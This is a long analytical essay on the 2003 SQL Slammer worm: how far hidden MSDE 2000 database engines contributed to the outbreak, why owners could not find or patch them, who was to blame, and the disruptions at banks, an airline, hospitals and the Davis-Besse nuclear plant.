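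Whether most victims ran MSDE 2000 depends partly on how many vulnerable copies each product put on the internet, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 140 products had each put 200 unpatched, reachable copies of MSDE 2000 on the internet, for a total of 28,000 machines. SQL Server was a single product, but Panko reports that Microsoft had sold more than a million copies. If one in twenty of a million copies was unpatched and reachable, SQL Server would account for 50,000 machines and have the majority. If the same 140 products had each put 500 copies of MSDE on the internet instead, MSDE would account for 70,000 machines and have the majority.

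The most widely used products on the list may also have contributed very little. Ray includes Office XP among the products that installed MSDE 2000, but Microsoft's *Office XP Users with MSDE 2000 Installed May Be Vulnerable* (2003) confirms that it did not install the engine automatically. If it had, Office XP had so many users that it could have contributed more than all the specialist products together. Project Server 2002 could install the engine, but its installer's default option did not, according to Microsoft's *Project Server users with MSDE 2000 installed may be vulnerable*. Application Center did install it by default, but it was a tool for managing groups of servers and presumably had far fewer users than Office.

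#### Whether MSDE 2000 could be reached

CERT/CC (2003) noted that some applications containing MSDE 2000 did not listen to the network by default, which is a reason to doubt the majority claim. Microsoft's later documentation, however, supports Ray's contrary statement that MSDE always listened on UDP port 1434. Microsoft's *How to help secure network connectivity for SQL Server 2000 local databases* says that every version before Service Pack 3a listened on that port regardless of configuration. According to Microsoft's notes for Service Pack 3a, a revision of Service Pack 3, an engine set to refuse network connections would now also stop using the port, and new installations of MSDE 2000 would refuse network connections by default.

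A vendor that had switched off MSDE's network connections in 2002 would therefore still have shipped an engine with the vulnerable port, 1434, open. CERT/CC may have assumed that switching off those connections also closed the port, which would have been understandable two days into the outbreak.

This removes one objection to the majority claim but doesn't establish it. The worm could infect a machine only if the engine was running and the worm's messages could reach it. Willison's point about firewalls is doubtful. Office desktops usually sat behind the company firewall because they didn't need to accept outside messages, whereas some servers had to be open to the internet. The more exposed copies of MSDE were probably on laptops and home computers.

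#### Reports from administrators

McReynolds's company is the best-documented example. It had recently upgraded the customer-management software on 32 computers used by its travelling sales staff, and the new version needed MSDE 2000. Slammer infected at least three of the 32 but none of the company's conventional SQL Servers. The first infected machine was on a home broadband connection without a firewall. Its user then dialled in to the company network to collect mail, and the network's filters caught the worm's outgoing messages. Two more machines brought the worm in over the company's private remote connection during the next 12 hours.

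Other administrators reported much larger numbers. One recalled seven years later, in SQLServerCentral's *SQL Slammer*, that his company had "literally thousands" of infected copies of MSDE. That is one company, and several copies could run on one machine, but thousands would still be a noticeable fraction of a worldwide count of 75,000. Another administrator wrote in SQLServerCentral's *Who's to Blame for the SQL Slammer Virus?* that most of the *unexpected* vulnerable machines had MSDE. This supports the majority claim less than it seems to, because it leaves out machines that administrators already knew were running SQL Server.

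Panko cites a news report that Russ Cooper of TruSecure found half of the 4,000 computers on his corporate network to be vulnerable. This is probably the same finding that Berinato describes as MSDE turning up in half of TruSecure's "clients". The word suggests customers, but Berinato uses it for desktop computers in the same passage. If the two findings are the same, they cover the computers on one network and don't show how many organisations had the engine. They also count computers that could have caught the worm, rather than those that did.

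Some of the early evidence that the worm was also spreading through MSDE was very thin. On the evening of the outbreak, someone asked about this on Bugtraq. St.Peters (2003), in *MS SQL WORM IS DESTROYING INTERNET BLOCK PORT 1434!*, replied that it probably was, because one of his dial-up customers seemed to have the worm. But his equipment had blocked the customer's messages because they carried random return addresses, and Slammer's messages did not, so he may have seen something else.

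Gerhards (2003) argued in *SQL Slammer Lessons* that MSDE was highly important to the worm's success because people installed it without realising. He was also sure that home computers with MSDE had added to the traffic, though he admitted he had no definite evidence. He named another group of victims, customers who rented space or machines in internet data centres and often had no firewall. Their machines had very fast connections, and many presumably ran the full SQL Server.

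Graham's later account in Errata Security's *10 years of Blaster* (2013) is hard to reconcile with the original claim. He recalled that Slammer, like Code Red before it, "had infected only servers", and that people could install this server software on desktop computers but seldom did. He was contrasting these worms with Blaster, which threatened every Windows desktop of the time, and may not have been thinking of MSDE when he chose his words. MSDE also ran on servers, so he could consistently believe that most victims had MSDE and that few were desktops. Ray's version is much harder to reconcile with Graham's 2013 account because it is specifically about client machines.

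#### Why the measurements cannot settle it

Moore and colleagues sorted the infected addresses by country and internet domain. They could not sort them by product from their data, because the worm sent the same packet from both SQL Server and MSDE. Querying the machines would not have helped much either. In Ray's demonstration, the Resolution Service answers a query with the machine's name, the engine's build number and the ways to connect, but not which of the two products is running.

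The count also covers a period when servers were more likely than desktops to be running. The worm started at half past midnight on a Saturday on the US east coast, when many office computers were off, and the count stopped after 30 minutes. *Group Estimates Slammer Damage at 1 Billion* (2003), a report in the trade magazine Redmond, described the problem returning on Monday as people started their desktops, and Ray mentions further infections during the week. None of these machines are among the 74,856. The count also does not show how many infected desktops inside a company shared one public address.

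Early in the spread, infected machines sent an average of 4,000 messages a second each, which requires an upload speed of about 14 megabits per second. A home connection with an upload speed of 128 kilobits per second could send only about 36 messages a second, so much of the early traffic must have come from machines with very good connections, in data centres, universities and large companies. However, a few fast machines can raise the average even when many others are slow, so this is better evidence of where the traffic came from than of what most of the victims were.

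Machines running MSDE 2000 were certainly a substantial part of the outbreak, and they may well have been most of the infected machines inside companies by Monday. There is less reason to think they were the majority in the first half hour, the only period for which anyone has a good count. Graham may have had data that showed otherwise, but neither Willison nor Ray reproduces any.

Even a reliable figure for MSDE's share would not show how many owners were unaware of the engine. Some people had the full SQL Server without their administrators' knowledge, since anyone with the disc could install it in a few minutes. McReynolds's company, on the other hand, knew about its copies of MSDE. Two days before they were due to upgrade the machines, its staff learned that the new sales software required the engine. Three people had three days to update all 32 computers, and they decided to leave MSDE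 unpatched.

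## Why owners could not find the engine or repair it

McReynolds's company could decide whether to patch its copies of MSDE. Many other owners could not, because nobody had told them about the flaw or they had not found the engine. Even when they found it, Microsoft's repair did not fit every copy.

### Who received the warning

Microsoft addressed its July 2002 bulletin to system administrators using SQL Server 2000 or MSDE 2000. The bulletin described MSDE as an engine that came with several Microsoft products, such as Visual Studio, but did not mention that other companies' products also contained it. An administrator who had none of those Microsoft products could reasonably have stopped reading there. In October, Microsoft (2002) repeated the description in MS02-056, the bulletin for a later cumulative patch, and again rated the danger to client systems as "None", this time in a table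 that explicitly covered MSDE 2000.

Owners of bundled engines therefore depended on the bundling vendors to warn them, but Lemos (2003) wrote in *Worm exposes apathy, Microsoft flaws* that developers who used MSDE may not have known that they were vulnerable.

CERT/CC kept a record of the organisations it contacted about the flaw, which it numbered VU#484891. CERT/CC lists 36 of them, with the date of each notice and whether the organisation's products were affected. A count of the entries gives:

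| Date of CERT/CC's notice | Organisations | Affected | Not affected | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2002 | 1 (Microsoft) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 26 January 2003 | 1 (Cisco) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 February 2003 | 1 (Nortel) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 13 February 2003 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 March 2003 | 21 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| Total | 36 | 11 | 2 | 23 |

Every organisation except Microsoft heard from CERT/CC only after the worm had struck, and 33 of them heard at least 19 days later. The largest group waited more than five weeks.

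The 23 marked "Unknown" had given CERT/CC no statement, but at least one of them, Internet Security Systems, knew about the worm, because Graham was analysing it there. BindView warned its customers in July 2002 and Veritas warned its customers on the day of the outbreak, although CERT/CC did not contact either company until 13 February. CERT/CC's notice dates are therefore poor evidence of when vendors learned of the flaw.

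CERT/CC could hardly have written to all the bundling vendors in July 2002, because nobody had published a list of them. Several of the organisations it contacted on 4 March 2003, including Affymetrix, Kaseya and the Czech bank Komercni Banka, had appeared on the sqlsecurity.com list by 28 February, and CERT/CC may have taken their names from it. Microsoft may not have had a complete list either, but it could reach many of the vendors. After the outbreak, it e-mailed its technology partners and pointed them to guidance for companies that shipped MSDE in their products. A similar e-mail in July 2002 would have given those companies six months to act before the outbreak.

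Some invented numbers show how easily a warning can get lost on its way through a vendor. Suppose that Microsoft has to tell the vendor, the vendor has to tell the customer, and whoever reads the vendor's notice has to tell the person who maintains the machine. If each of these steps works 80% of the time, the share of owners who hear the warning is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.512$$

or 51%. An administrator who reads Microsoft's bulletins directly depends on a single step, so 80% of such administrators would hear it. For 90% of the owners of bundled engines to hear it, each step would have to work about 96.5% of the time.

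The calculation gives only an average. When a vendor says nothing, all of its customers miss the warning together, however careful they are.

### Searching for the engine

A tool that inspects the whole machine can find a component the owner has never heard of. Microsoft offered two tools for finding missing patches, the Microsoft Baseline Security Analyzer (MBSA) and HFNetChk, but both failed to detect the flaw in 2002, according to *A response to Bruce Schneier on MS patch management and Sapphire* (Coombs, 2003).

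Both tools checked the machine against a hand-compiled list of patches in a file called mssecure.xml. Microsoft's copy of the list lacked the necessary information about ssnetlib.dll, the program file that contained the flaw. Shavlik Technologies, which had written the tools for Microsoft under contract, kept its own copy, which had this information months before the worm. But the version of HFNetChk that Microsoft distributed used Microsoft's copy by default. To get Shavlik's list automatically, an administrator had to download a newer version of the tool from Shavlik.

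Coombs concluded that none of Microsoft's scanning tools could have helped administrators avoid the worm. This slightly overstates his evidence, because he also says Microsoft had updated HFNetChk's list a couple of weeks before the outbreak, so anyone who ran the tool in that time would have seen a warning. But by then Microsoft was directing customers to MBSA, whose graphical version checked only a baseline set of updates by default. Windows Update did not cover SQL Server. Microsoft offered SQL Server patches only through TechNet, its website for IT professionals, as Tech Monitor reported, and someone who used a payroll program had no reason to go there.

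Some administrators searched their own networks. One, writing for SQLServerCentral, recommended listing all a company's network addresses and scanning them every month for SQL Server. Most of the users this administrator asked to update MSDE had not known they had it. Scanning can evidently find hidden copies, but someone has to be responsible for it, and it misses any machine that is switched off or away from the office during the scan.

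After the outbreak, Microsoft released three tools for finding and repairing vulnerable copies. Microsoft's *Overview of Version 3.0 of the SQL Server 2000 Security Tools* describes them:

| Tool | Where it worked | What it did | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL Scan | One machine or a whole network | Found copies of SQL Server 2000 and MSDE 2000 and tried to shut down the vulnerable ones | Missed copies on Windows 98, Windows ME and the home edition of Windows XP; needed a network administrator's rights to scan other machines |
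| SQL Check | One machine | Found vulnerable copies and disabled them | Could report copies on Windows 98 and ME but not disable them |
| SQL Critical Update | One machine | Replaced the faulty files or temporarily disabled the engine | Repaired MSDE only if the tool and the engine were in the same language |

SQL Scan and SQL Check also tried to identify the package that had installed each copy of MSDE, which could help an owner work out which product it belonged to.

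The first versions wrongly reported machines as vulnerable even when their owners were among the few who had installed the July patch. In *Microsoft Hustles to Disinfect SQL Server* (Vaas, 2003), Microsoft product manager Sheryl Tullis admitted that it was "a little difficult" to tell when the patch had finished installing. Microsoft planned the third version for mid-February, partly to help people who had MSDE but were not database administrators, did not know how to install patches, and had needed such a tool since July.

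### Installing the repair

Administrators had to install the July patch by hand, copying files into several folders. They also had to change permissions and registry settings, according to Berinato's article in the magazine CSO. To check the result, they compared file dates with a list on Microsoft's website. Jason Fossen of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, called the patch labour-intensive even by the standards of other patches, in ESJ's *Killing Slammer Is Not Enough* (2003). A network engineer at the University of Minnesota's Crookston campus told Vaas that this work was the main reason his staff had not installed it. The work was tolerable on a few servers, but SQLServerCentral's administrator called it a logistical nightmare for anyone with hundreds of laptops and desktops running MSDE.

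The patch also required an engine that already had Service Pack 2. The copy in Kaseya's product was the original release, with no service pack, so its owners would have had to install Service Pack 2 first. That could be difficult with MSDE, because Microsoft had supplied the engine in 16 standard installation packages and its Service Pack 2 download could upgrade only copies installed from the first.

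Service Pack 3 included the repair and worked with all 16 packages. Some vendors, however, had used merge modules to build the engine into their own installers. This made the engine easier to ship, but it also in effect created new packages. Microsoft's *How to Determine the Download Files You Need for Upgrading* explains that owners of these customised copies could not use Microsoft's download and had to get a patch file from the vendor. If the vendor had gone out of business, its customers presumably had nobody to ask. Microsoft later advised vendors to have new installers start MSDE's own setup program instead.

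To find out which kind of copy they had, owners had to open the registry, find an entry called ProductCode and look up its value in a table on Microsoft's website. Microsoft's instructions for users of Visual FoxPro, one of its programming tools, told those with a standard package to download the service pack in the right language, unpack it and type a long command that included the original package's name and an administrator's password. If the package name was wrong, users might get an error message about the name of the engine's instance instead. The instructions also warned that a mistake in the registry could force users to reinstall Windows.

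Vendor support did not always make repair easy. On 28 January an owner of Cisco's Unity voicemail system, who signed as Ginger (2003), wrote on Cisco's forum that Service Pack 2 would not install on the engine and that Cisco's support staff already had the case. Someone replied that service packs did not always update the registry correctly, so the security patch's installer might not detect Service Pack 2. They suggested entering the version number in the registry by hand. Lightspeed Systems, another bundling vendor, told customers who had an older version or did not know which version they had to contact its support staff immediately.

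### Repairs that caused new problems

Owners had good reasons to be careful with patches. Shawn Hernan, who led CERT/CC's team for handling flaws, told CSO that some financial institutions required six weeks of testing before they installed a patch. Software vendors often took months to certify that a patch would not break their products. A bank that waited four months for its vendor and then tested for six weeks would have used about 160 of the 185 days between the patch and the worm.

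One of Microsoft's updates could undo the repair. On 30 October 2002 the company released hotfix 317748 for a performance problem in SQL Server. The hotfix included an old, vulnerable version of ssnetlib.dll, which could overwrite the repaired file. In the 31 January 2003 edition of MS02-056, Microsoft told administrators who already had the security patch to answer "no" when prompted to overwrite files during the hotfix installation.

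It is unclear how many machines this exposed to the worm. Russ Cooper of TruSecure told Reuters (2003) that most people would not have known how to install the hotfix safely. Rick Miller, a Microsoft spokesman, said he knew of no customer who had installed it and then caught the worm. Berinato wrote in CSO that Slammer did infect servers that conflicting patches had made vulnerable, but he did not name any. Microsoft eventually removed the conflict by reissuing its cumulative patch with the hotfix included, according to its *A denial of service security issue about the W32.Slammer worm*.

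Early in the outbreak, Microsoft recommended Service Pack 3, which was supposed to be the simpler fix, but Cooper soon learned that MAS 500, an accounting product from Best Software, would not run with it. According to Berinato, MAS 500 customers who installed the service pack had to reformat their machines and start again. For them the repair was probably worse than the worm, which did not alter their data. In its upgrade instructions, Microsoft told owners to check with the application's vendor first, which was sensible but slow during an outbreak.

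Cooper also worried about Monday, when people would switch on their office computers. A machine that had been off all weekend was clean, but one infected machine on the same network, like those that brought the worm into McReynolds's company, could infect it within seconds. Berinato points out that finding and patching millions of client machines with MSDE was a much bigger job than patching thousands of SQL Servers.

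### Microsoft's own infection

Microsoft had written the engine, the patch and the tools, but the worm still spread through its network. The Register's *MS struggles to contain the Slammer worm* published leaked memos from that weekend. Traffic on the corporate network jumped at about 10 p.m. Pacific time on Friday, making nearly all services extremely slow. At 5 a.m. staff were still working out which patch would fully protect their systems. At 12:35 p.m., more than 14 hours after the trouble began, a memo announced that the July patch would be ready within the hour for automatic installation on SQL Servers outside the data centre. Staff were still looking for the best way to patch the data centre.

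InformationWeek's *Microsoft Was Vulnerable To Worm 2* (2003) quotes Miller as saying that some administrators "didn't get around to it when they should have", but he would not say how many machines were affected. *What could have been done differently?* (Donelan, 2003) quotes a New York Times report in which he said that Microsoft, like the rest of the industry, struggled to get every machine patched.

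Mike Nash, the vice president in charge of Microsoft's security business, told CNET that any employee could install almost any Microsoft product for testing. He had several test machines under his own desk, probably with port 1434 open. Patching such machines had seemed unimportant because nobody minded if they failed, but Slammer showed that they could still do a lot of damage to everyone else on the network.

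Nash also said that Microsoft had blocked port 1434 at the edge of its network but did not block it between buildings until after the worm struck. If the outer block was in place that Friday, the worm must have entered another way, perhaps through a laptop or a remote connection.

It is uncertain how many infected machines had unnoticed copies of MSDE. Miller and Nash spoke of unpatched and test machines, which could equally have been running the full SQL Server. The suggestion that MSDE was responsible comes from the administrator who wrote for SQLServerCentral, who did not work for Microsoft and gave no evidence from inside the company. The memos are more useful as evidence of how hard the repair was, because even staff who could ask the people who had built SQL Server needed so much time.

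### The dispute over blame

Many people blamed the administrators. Microsoft's chief security officer, Scott Charney, told Reuters that the most important lesson was to keep systems patched. Johannes Ullrich, who ran the security site Incidents.org, told Lemos that companies should have applied a six-month-old patch. Marc Maiffret of the security firm eEye agreed that customers could have protected themselves, but added that managers who gave their technical staff too little money or authority might share the blame. An eWeek columnist thought it irrational to treat the outbreak as proof that Microsoft's approach to patching had failed.

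Berinato, in CSO, argues that the patching process was unworkable. CERT/CC published 4,200 new flaws in 2002, and administrators could neither install every patch at once nor spend weeks testing each one. He attributes the large number of machines still vulnerable to the complexity and fragility of the systems, not to laziness. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist whose company monitored other firms' networks, told InformationWeek that criticising customers for failing to patch was very much like blaming the victim. Even Microsoft's UK security chief, Stuart Okin, conceded in Tech Monitor that a supplier could easily tell customers to deploy a patch, but customers had to test their applications first.

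Slammer could not have spread among machines that all had a working patch, so Berinato goes too far when he denies that patching every machine would have prevented it. But he is probably right that no realistic effort would have patched enough of them. If owners had patched nearly three quarters of the 75,000 machines, about 20,000 would have remained, and by the calculation in the previous section, the worm could still have infected most of those in about 11 minutes.

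Peter Tippett, TruSecure's chief technology officer, told CSO that companies should respond to the flood of patches by installing fewer of them and closing ports they did not need, because only about 2% of flaws ever led to attacks. TruSecure sold advice on which patches mattered, so Tippett had an interest in this argument. His argument also does little to excuse administrators who knew they ran SQL Server, because Microsoft had rated this flaw critical and Litchfield had publicly shown working attack code.

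The best argument against the administrators is that they could have blocked the port. In July, Microsoft had recommended blocking port 1434 at the firewall on any network without SQL Servers connected to the internet. This protected every copy of the engine on the network from direct outside attack, including copies nobody knew about, without the risk of breaking an accounting program. SQLServerCentral's administrator mainly blamed firewall staff and database administrators for this reason. But a company firewall could not protect a laptop on a home connection, and many small offices had nobody who would have read the bulletin.

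The patch was available for six months before the worm spread, so an administrator who ran SQL Server and read the bulletin had a fair chance to install it or block the port. Someone with a bundled engine might have had to learn that the engine existed, identify the package it came from and wait for a vendor to supply a patch file. It therefore makes little sense to judge all the victims by those six months.

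Microsoft could have made this much easier in July. During the weekend of the outbreak it reissued its latest patch with an installer, which Microsoft (2003) said would make patching easier for administrators. Within weeks it also had SQL Critical Update, whose third version could repair any copy of MSDE 2000, even a customised one, without the vendor's help. Neither tool depended on anything Microsoft learned from the worm. Nash accepted much of this criticism, telling CNET that Microsoft's work was done only when most customers had installed a patch.

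The vendors that bundled the engine got much less attention in this dispute, though they had chosen it and were best placed to know which customers had it.

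## What failed at banks, an airline, hospitals and a nuclear plant, and why

Slammer could have disrupted an organisation that weekend in at least three ways, though accounts often list the failed cash machines, the delayed flights and the nuclear plant together as if they had one cause. The organisation might have had an infected copy of MSDE 2000 that nobody there knew about, or an infected SQL Server that its administrators knew about but had not successfully patched. Or it might have had no infected machines and lost its connections because other people's machines were flooding the networks it relied on.

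The most relevant cases for studying hidden components are infections through a copy of MSDE that the owner didn't know about. They are also the hardest to prove, because that requires a record of both which engine the worm infected and whether the owner knew it was there.

### What the accounts establish

The three causes look much the same to an observer, because in each case computers stop reaching each other and staff go back to paper. Moore and colleagues concluded that the large majority of disruptions came from infected machines inside the victim's own network, which filled the site's internet connection or crashed its network equipment. A report that a company's network was flooded therefore does not mean that the traffic came from outside.

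A few infected machines could disrupt a network. Panko describes a company where two infected servers caused so many connections that the firewall ran out of memory. A desktop computer with a forgotten copy of MSDE could do similar harm if it had a fast connection to the rest of the building, so we can infer little from the severity of a disruption about which product was responsible.

In the table, "not established" means that the published accounts leave the point open.

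| Who was affected | What failed | What the worm infected | Did the owner know it had the engine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | Most cash machines, online banking, call centres | SQL Server 2000 | Yes |
| First Data, a payment processor | Not established | MSDE on workstations | Not established |
| FleetBank | Small parts of the internal network | MSDE inside other products | Not established |
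| Countrywide Financial, a mortgage firm | Website and other systems | Not established | Not established |
| American Express | Website | Not established | Not established |
| Some Canadian banks | Cash machines | Not established | Not established |
| Continental Airlines | Ticketing, check-in kiosks, website | Not established | Not established |
| Atlanta Journal-Constitution | Production of the Sunday paper | Not established | Not established |
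| Emergency-call centre, Bellevue | Data-entry terminals | Not established | Not established |
| Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | Hospital network | MSDE on desktops | Not established |
| Covenant Health Care | Network of six hospitals | Not established | Not established |
| Vanderbilt University Medical Center | Links between clinical workstations | SQL Server | Yes, at least in some departments |
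| Microsoft | Corporate network | SQL Server, perhaps also MSDE | Yes, for at least some machines |
| Davis-Besse nuclear plant | Two monitoring systems | SQL Server 2000 | Not established |
| Some power utilities | Commands to equipment | Not established | Not established |
| Internet users in South Korea | Internet access | Mostly other people's machines | Does not apply |

In half of these 16 cases, the accounts do not identify the infected engine, or even establish that the organisation had one. MSDE appears in three, but nobody recorded whether those organisations already knew they had it. None of the well-known disruptions has therefore been shown to come from an engine that the owner did not know it had.

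Such cases may not have been rare, because reporters mostly asked companies whether they had installed the patch and seldom asked how the engine had got onto the machine. The famous failures also happened on Saturday, when many office computers were off. On Monday, the Associated Press reported that administrators might have missed many machines during repairs because those machines ran the desktop engine. Russ Cooper of TruSecure said that the trouble had moved from servers to desktops, and Chris Rouland of Internet Security Systems said that it now mainly affected particular organisations, not the internet as a whole. Hidden copies of MSDE may have done much of their damage in those offices, which the press covered less.

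### Cash machines and card accounts

Bank of America had the best-known failure. Most of its 13,000 cash machines could not process transactions for part of Saturday, Krebs reported in *Internet Worm Hits Airline, Banks* (2003). *BofA ATMs impacted by computer worm* (ATM Marketplace, 2003) reported that customer service staff could not look up customers' information either, but that many of the machines, perhaps most, were working again by mid-afternoon.

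That night, engineers argued about the cause on the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list. One assumed that the bank must have had SQL Servers on its network, and Charles Sprickman replied that this did not necessarily follow.

On Monday the bank's spokeswoman, Lisa Gagnon, said in American Banker's *B of A* that the bank had received the patch in July and again in October. She said that the bank had applied it, but that either it had not worked or the bank had missed some servers. If the patch did not work, the 30 October hotfix might explain why, because it could restore the vulnerable file. Gagnon did not mention the hotfix.

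On either explanation, the bank knew that it ran SQL Server and that Microsoft's warning applied to it. If it missed some servers, its own inventory was incomplete. A company can know that it uses a product without knowing where every copy is.

It is less clear how the infection stopped the cash machines. A cash machine has to check with the bank's computers before it pays out, so it would fail if the worm had either disabled a database server or blocked the network in between with its traffic. Neither report says the cash machines themselves were infected.

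First Data, the largest processor of financial transactions, blamed MSDE. Its spokeswoman, Nancy Etheredge, told American Banker that the company had patched most of its SQL Servers, but that no patch was available for workstations running MSDE until early Sunday. This seems wrong, because Microsoft had added MSDE 2000 to its bulletin the previous July. She may have been thinking of the version with an installer that Microsoft issued during the weekend of the outbreak. Still, an organisation that read Microsoft's first announcement, which omitted MSDE, and missed the correction a day later would have patched its servers but not its workstations, as First Data did.

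First Data's problems may also have affected Bank One, which said that it had applied the patches as they came out and that its own systems worked normally. But its credit card customers could not see their accounts online for part of Saturday, and Bank One paid First Data to process its cards. First Data could not confirm any specific difficulty with online statements, so the link is only probable. If it is real, Bank One could not have found the cause by checking its own machines.

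FleetBank's infections were more clearly tied to bundled engines. Eric Hacker, the bank's security information architect, told IT World Canada a year later that the worm had infected machines running products that used MSDE, including antivirus software. Those machines took down small parts of the bank's network, but customers noticed nothing. He did not say whether the bank had known these products contained a database.

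The Associated Press's *Internet Attack Rattles Assumptions* covers several more financial firms but doesn't explain what happened inside them. Countrywide Financial, the largest US mortgage lender to households, kept its website closed for most of Monday and expected to need until early Tuesday to repair all its computers and check its systems. Machines inside the company were therefore probably infected, but the repairs don't show which database engine they ran. American Express customers could not reach the company's website during parts of the weekend, and customers of some large Canadian banks could not withdraw cash.

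Banks had little reason to disclose more. Suzanne Gorman chaired the body through which large US financial firms share information about attacks. She told Krebs that the worm had affected many of its members but declined to give details.

Rick Fleming of the security firm Digital Defense said in CU Times' *SQL Slammer worm races through Internet hits online banking ATMs* (2003) that the worm had not directly affected any of his credit union clients. They had installed the patches, and their firewalls blocked the ports the worm used.

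### Continental Airlines, a newspaper and an emergency-call centre

Continental Airlines delayed and cancelled flights after the worm overwhelmed its online ticketing systems and check-in kiosks, its spokesman Jeff Awalt told Krebs. The airline restored both by mid-afternoon on Saturday. Its website was down for most of Sunday, and callers to its reservations line waited more than 140 minutes.

"Overwhelmed" suggests too much traffic, but Awalt did not say where the traffic came from. Continental may have had infected SQL Servers, infected desktops or neither. The second failure, on Sunday, makes a purely external cause somewhat less likely, since traffic on the wider internet had fallen sharply by then. But the airline could have taken the website down to make repairs.

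The Atlanta Journal-Constitution delayed the first edition of its Sunday paper because the worm interfered with its computer networks. The Associated Press and the Philadelphia Inquirer also had publishing problems. None of the three explained what the worm had infected.

The emergency-call centre in Bellevue, Washington, near Seattle, served two suburban police departments and at least 14 fire departments. The Associated Press reported that the worm incapacitated the centre and that dispatchers worked with pencil and paper for hours. Moore and colleagues specify that the centre's data-entry terminals failed. Dispatchers writing on paper were presumably still taking calls, so "incapacitated" probably overstates what happened.

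Neither account says what software the Bellevue centre used, or whether any of its own machines had the worm, so we can't tell whether a bundled engine caused this failure. Firehouse Software, a product for fire departments, was on the sqlsecurity.com list with MSDE 2000, and a call centre's staff might well not have known about a database inside such a product.

### The hospitals

Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston is the best-documented case of a well-known institution that patched its servers but was still infected through MSDE. Panko writes that the hospital patched all its servers in July 2002, but infected client computers running MSDE still caused heavy congestion. Berinato also reports that the hospital had patched its SQL Servers and was infected through MSDE. Panko mentions a Boston medical center that slowed down for about six hours and processed patient orders on paper.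 He almost certainly means Beth Israel, since he took this from the same news report.

The hospital's chief information officer, John Halamka, supported the main part of this story a year later. He told IT World Canada that infected desktops in the research wing had slowed the entire hospital network and interrupted the systems that doctors and nurses used to track patients. He does not name MSDE in the article, but desktops in a research wing fit the earlier accounts well.

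The article does not say how the worm got in. Afterwards the hospital began to decrypt and inspect traffic from its private remote connections before letting it through the firewall, which suggests its staff suspected those connections. The hospital also automated patching and tightened its rules for every device on the network. Both measures make sense if the weak point was a group of desktops that the July repairs had not covered.

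Beth Israel probably didn't know about those copies of MSDE, though nobody says so outright. It had been quick to patch all its servers in July, and would probably have dealt with the desktops too if it had known they were vulnerable. But it could have known and decided to wait, as McReynolds's company did. It is also unclear from the accounts whether the engine came inside another vendor's product or with Microsoft's own programming tools, which researchers might well have installed.

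Much less is known about Covenant Health Care, where a six-hospital network went down and doctors also returned to paper. Frank Clark, its chief information officer, told Berinato that he was reluctant to install individual fixes and preferred to wait for the vendor to certify them in a service pack. The first service pack with the repair came out only eight days before the worm, so that policy would have left the SQL Servers Covenant knew about vulnerable until then.

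Berinato argues that Covenant would have gone down even if Clark had installed every patch he was supposed to. That may be true, and Beth Israel shows one way it could happen. But Berinato does not say which component the worm infected at Covenant, so his claim is hard to check.

At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, clinical workstations could not communicate with each other or with other services, according to the hospital's news service, VUMC. This slowed admissions, laboratory and radiology results, and orders to the pharmacy. Officials declared an internal disaster and put the hospital on full diversion, which generally means asking ambulances to take patients elsewhere. The hospital said it lost no patient data.

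The hospital's central network team isolated and cleaned the infected servers. The article told individuals and departments whose SQL Servers had lost their connection to call the help desk. Departments evidently ran some of these servers themselves. The people who ran a server presumably knew what it was, but the network team may not have known it existed, so whether the hospital knew about an engine depends on which staff one means.

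Hospitals also had equipment that few people thought of as computers. According to Panko, the US Department of Veterans Affairs warned that some photographic, pharmaceutical and medical equipment contained the vulnerable code. But none of the accounts of these three hospitals traces the infection to a medical device.

### Networks flooded by other people's machines

South Korea is the best example of people losing service without having an infected machine. The country lost almost all its internet service, according to Krebs, and about 70% of its households were connected. Moore and colleagues found only 12% of their 74,856 infected addresses there, or about 8,800. Even if the true number was several times higher, nearly everyone who lost service must have lost it because of someone else's machine.

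Panko adds that the worm struck at the start of the Asian business day and restricted trading on South Korea's stock exchange, helping to push its index down by 2.7%. The timing is wrong, since 05:30 UTC was 2:30 p.m. on a Saturday in Seoul. Any effect on trading presumably came on Monday, when a South Korean official told the Associated Press that internet service was stable, though not fully restored. A fall in share prices that day could have had many other causes.

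The monitoring firm Matrix NetSystems found that networks were losing about 20% of packets at the height of the outbreak, compared with about 1% normally. It also measured very long delays at US government websites, including those of the Departments of Agriculture and Commerce. Measurements from outside cannot show whether a department had infected servers or only a congested connection.

Some of the affected services had seemed to be separate from the internet. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute told IT World Canada that people had discovered connections they did not know they had, and that nothing could get through once traffic filled the routers they shared with the internet. This might explain some of the trouble at power utilities. CBS News' *Nuke Plants Get Internet Warning* cites a North American Electric Reliability Council report that Slammer had blocked commands used to operate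 some utilities, though no customers lost power. CBS does not say whether the utilities had infected machines or shared a network with someone who did.

In such cases an organisation could have known every component in its own products and still have lost service. Counting these cases as MSDE failures would be a mistake, because they are evidence about shared networks.

### The Davis-Besse nuclear plant

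FirstEnergy ran the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, on Lake Erie at Oak Harbor, Ohio, at the time. The plant had been shut down since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the steel head of the reactor vessel. The reactor contained no fuel when the worm arrived.

The NRC described the event in Information Notice 2003-14, issued to plant operators in August 2003. Computers at the plant began to slow down on the morning of 25 January. By 4:50 p.m. the operators had lost the Safety Parameter Display System, which shows the plant's most important measurements on one screen, and it stayed down for 4 hours 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. they had also lost the plant process computer, which was unavailable for 6 hours 9 minutes, leaving them without both systems for nearly four and a half hours.

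The display failed more than 16 hours after the outbreak began. The worm infected most of its victims within minutes, too fast for anyone to react, but FirstEnergy had several hours between the first signs of trouble and the loss of the display. Microsoft and CERT/CC both issued warnings that day. An engineer who had linked the slow computers to those warnings might have saved the monitoring systems by disconnecting a server.

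#### How the worm got in

FirstEnergy's corporate firewall blocked port 1434, which the worm used. But a consultant who supplied an application for one of FirstEnergy's servers had a T1 line, a leased digital connection, into the corporate network that bypassed the firewall. The worm infected a server at the consultant's company, travelled down the line and infected corporate servers that had the port open. It also spread to the plant's network, which was linked to the corporate network.

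The worm came in through a T1 line, but that line was probably too slow to have caused the overload. A T1 line carries about 1.5 megabits per second, enough for a little over 400 copies of the worm a second by Weaver and colleagues' calculation. One infected server on a fast local network could send many times more, so the traffic that overloaded the plant most likely came from machines on FirstEnergy's own networks.

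Shutting down the server removed the worm. Staff also isolated the server from the plant's network, installed Microsoft's patch and then reconnected it.

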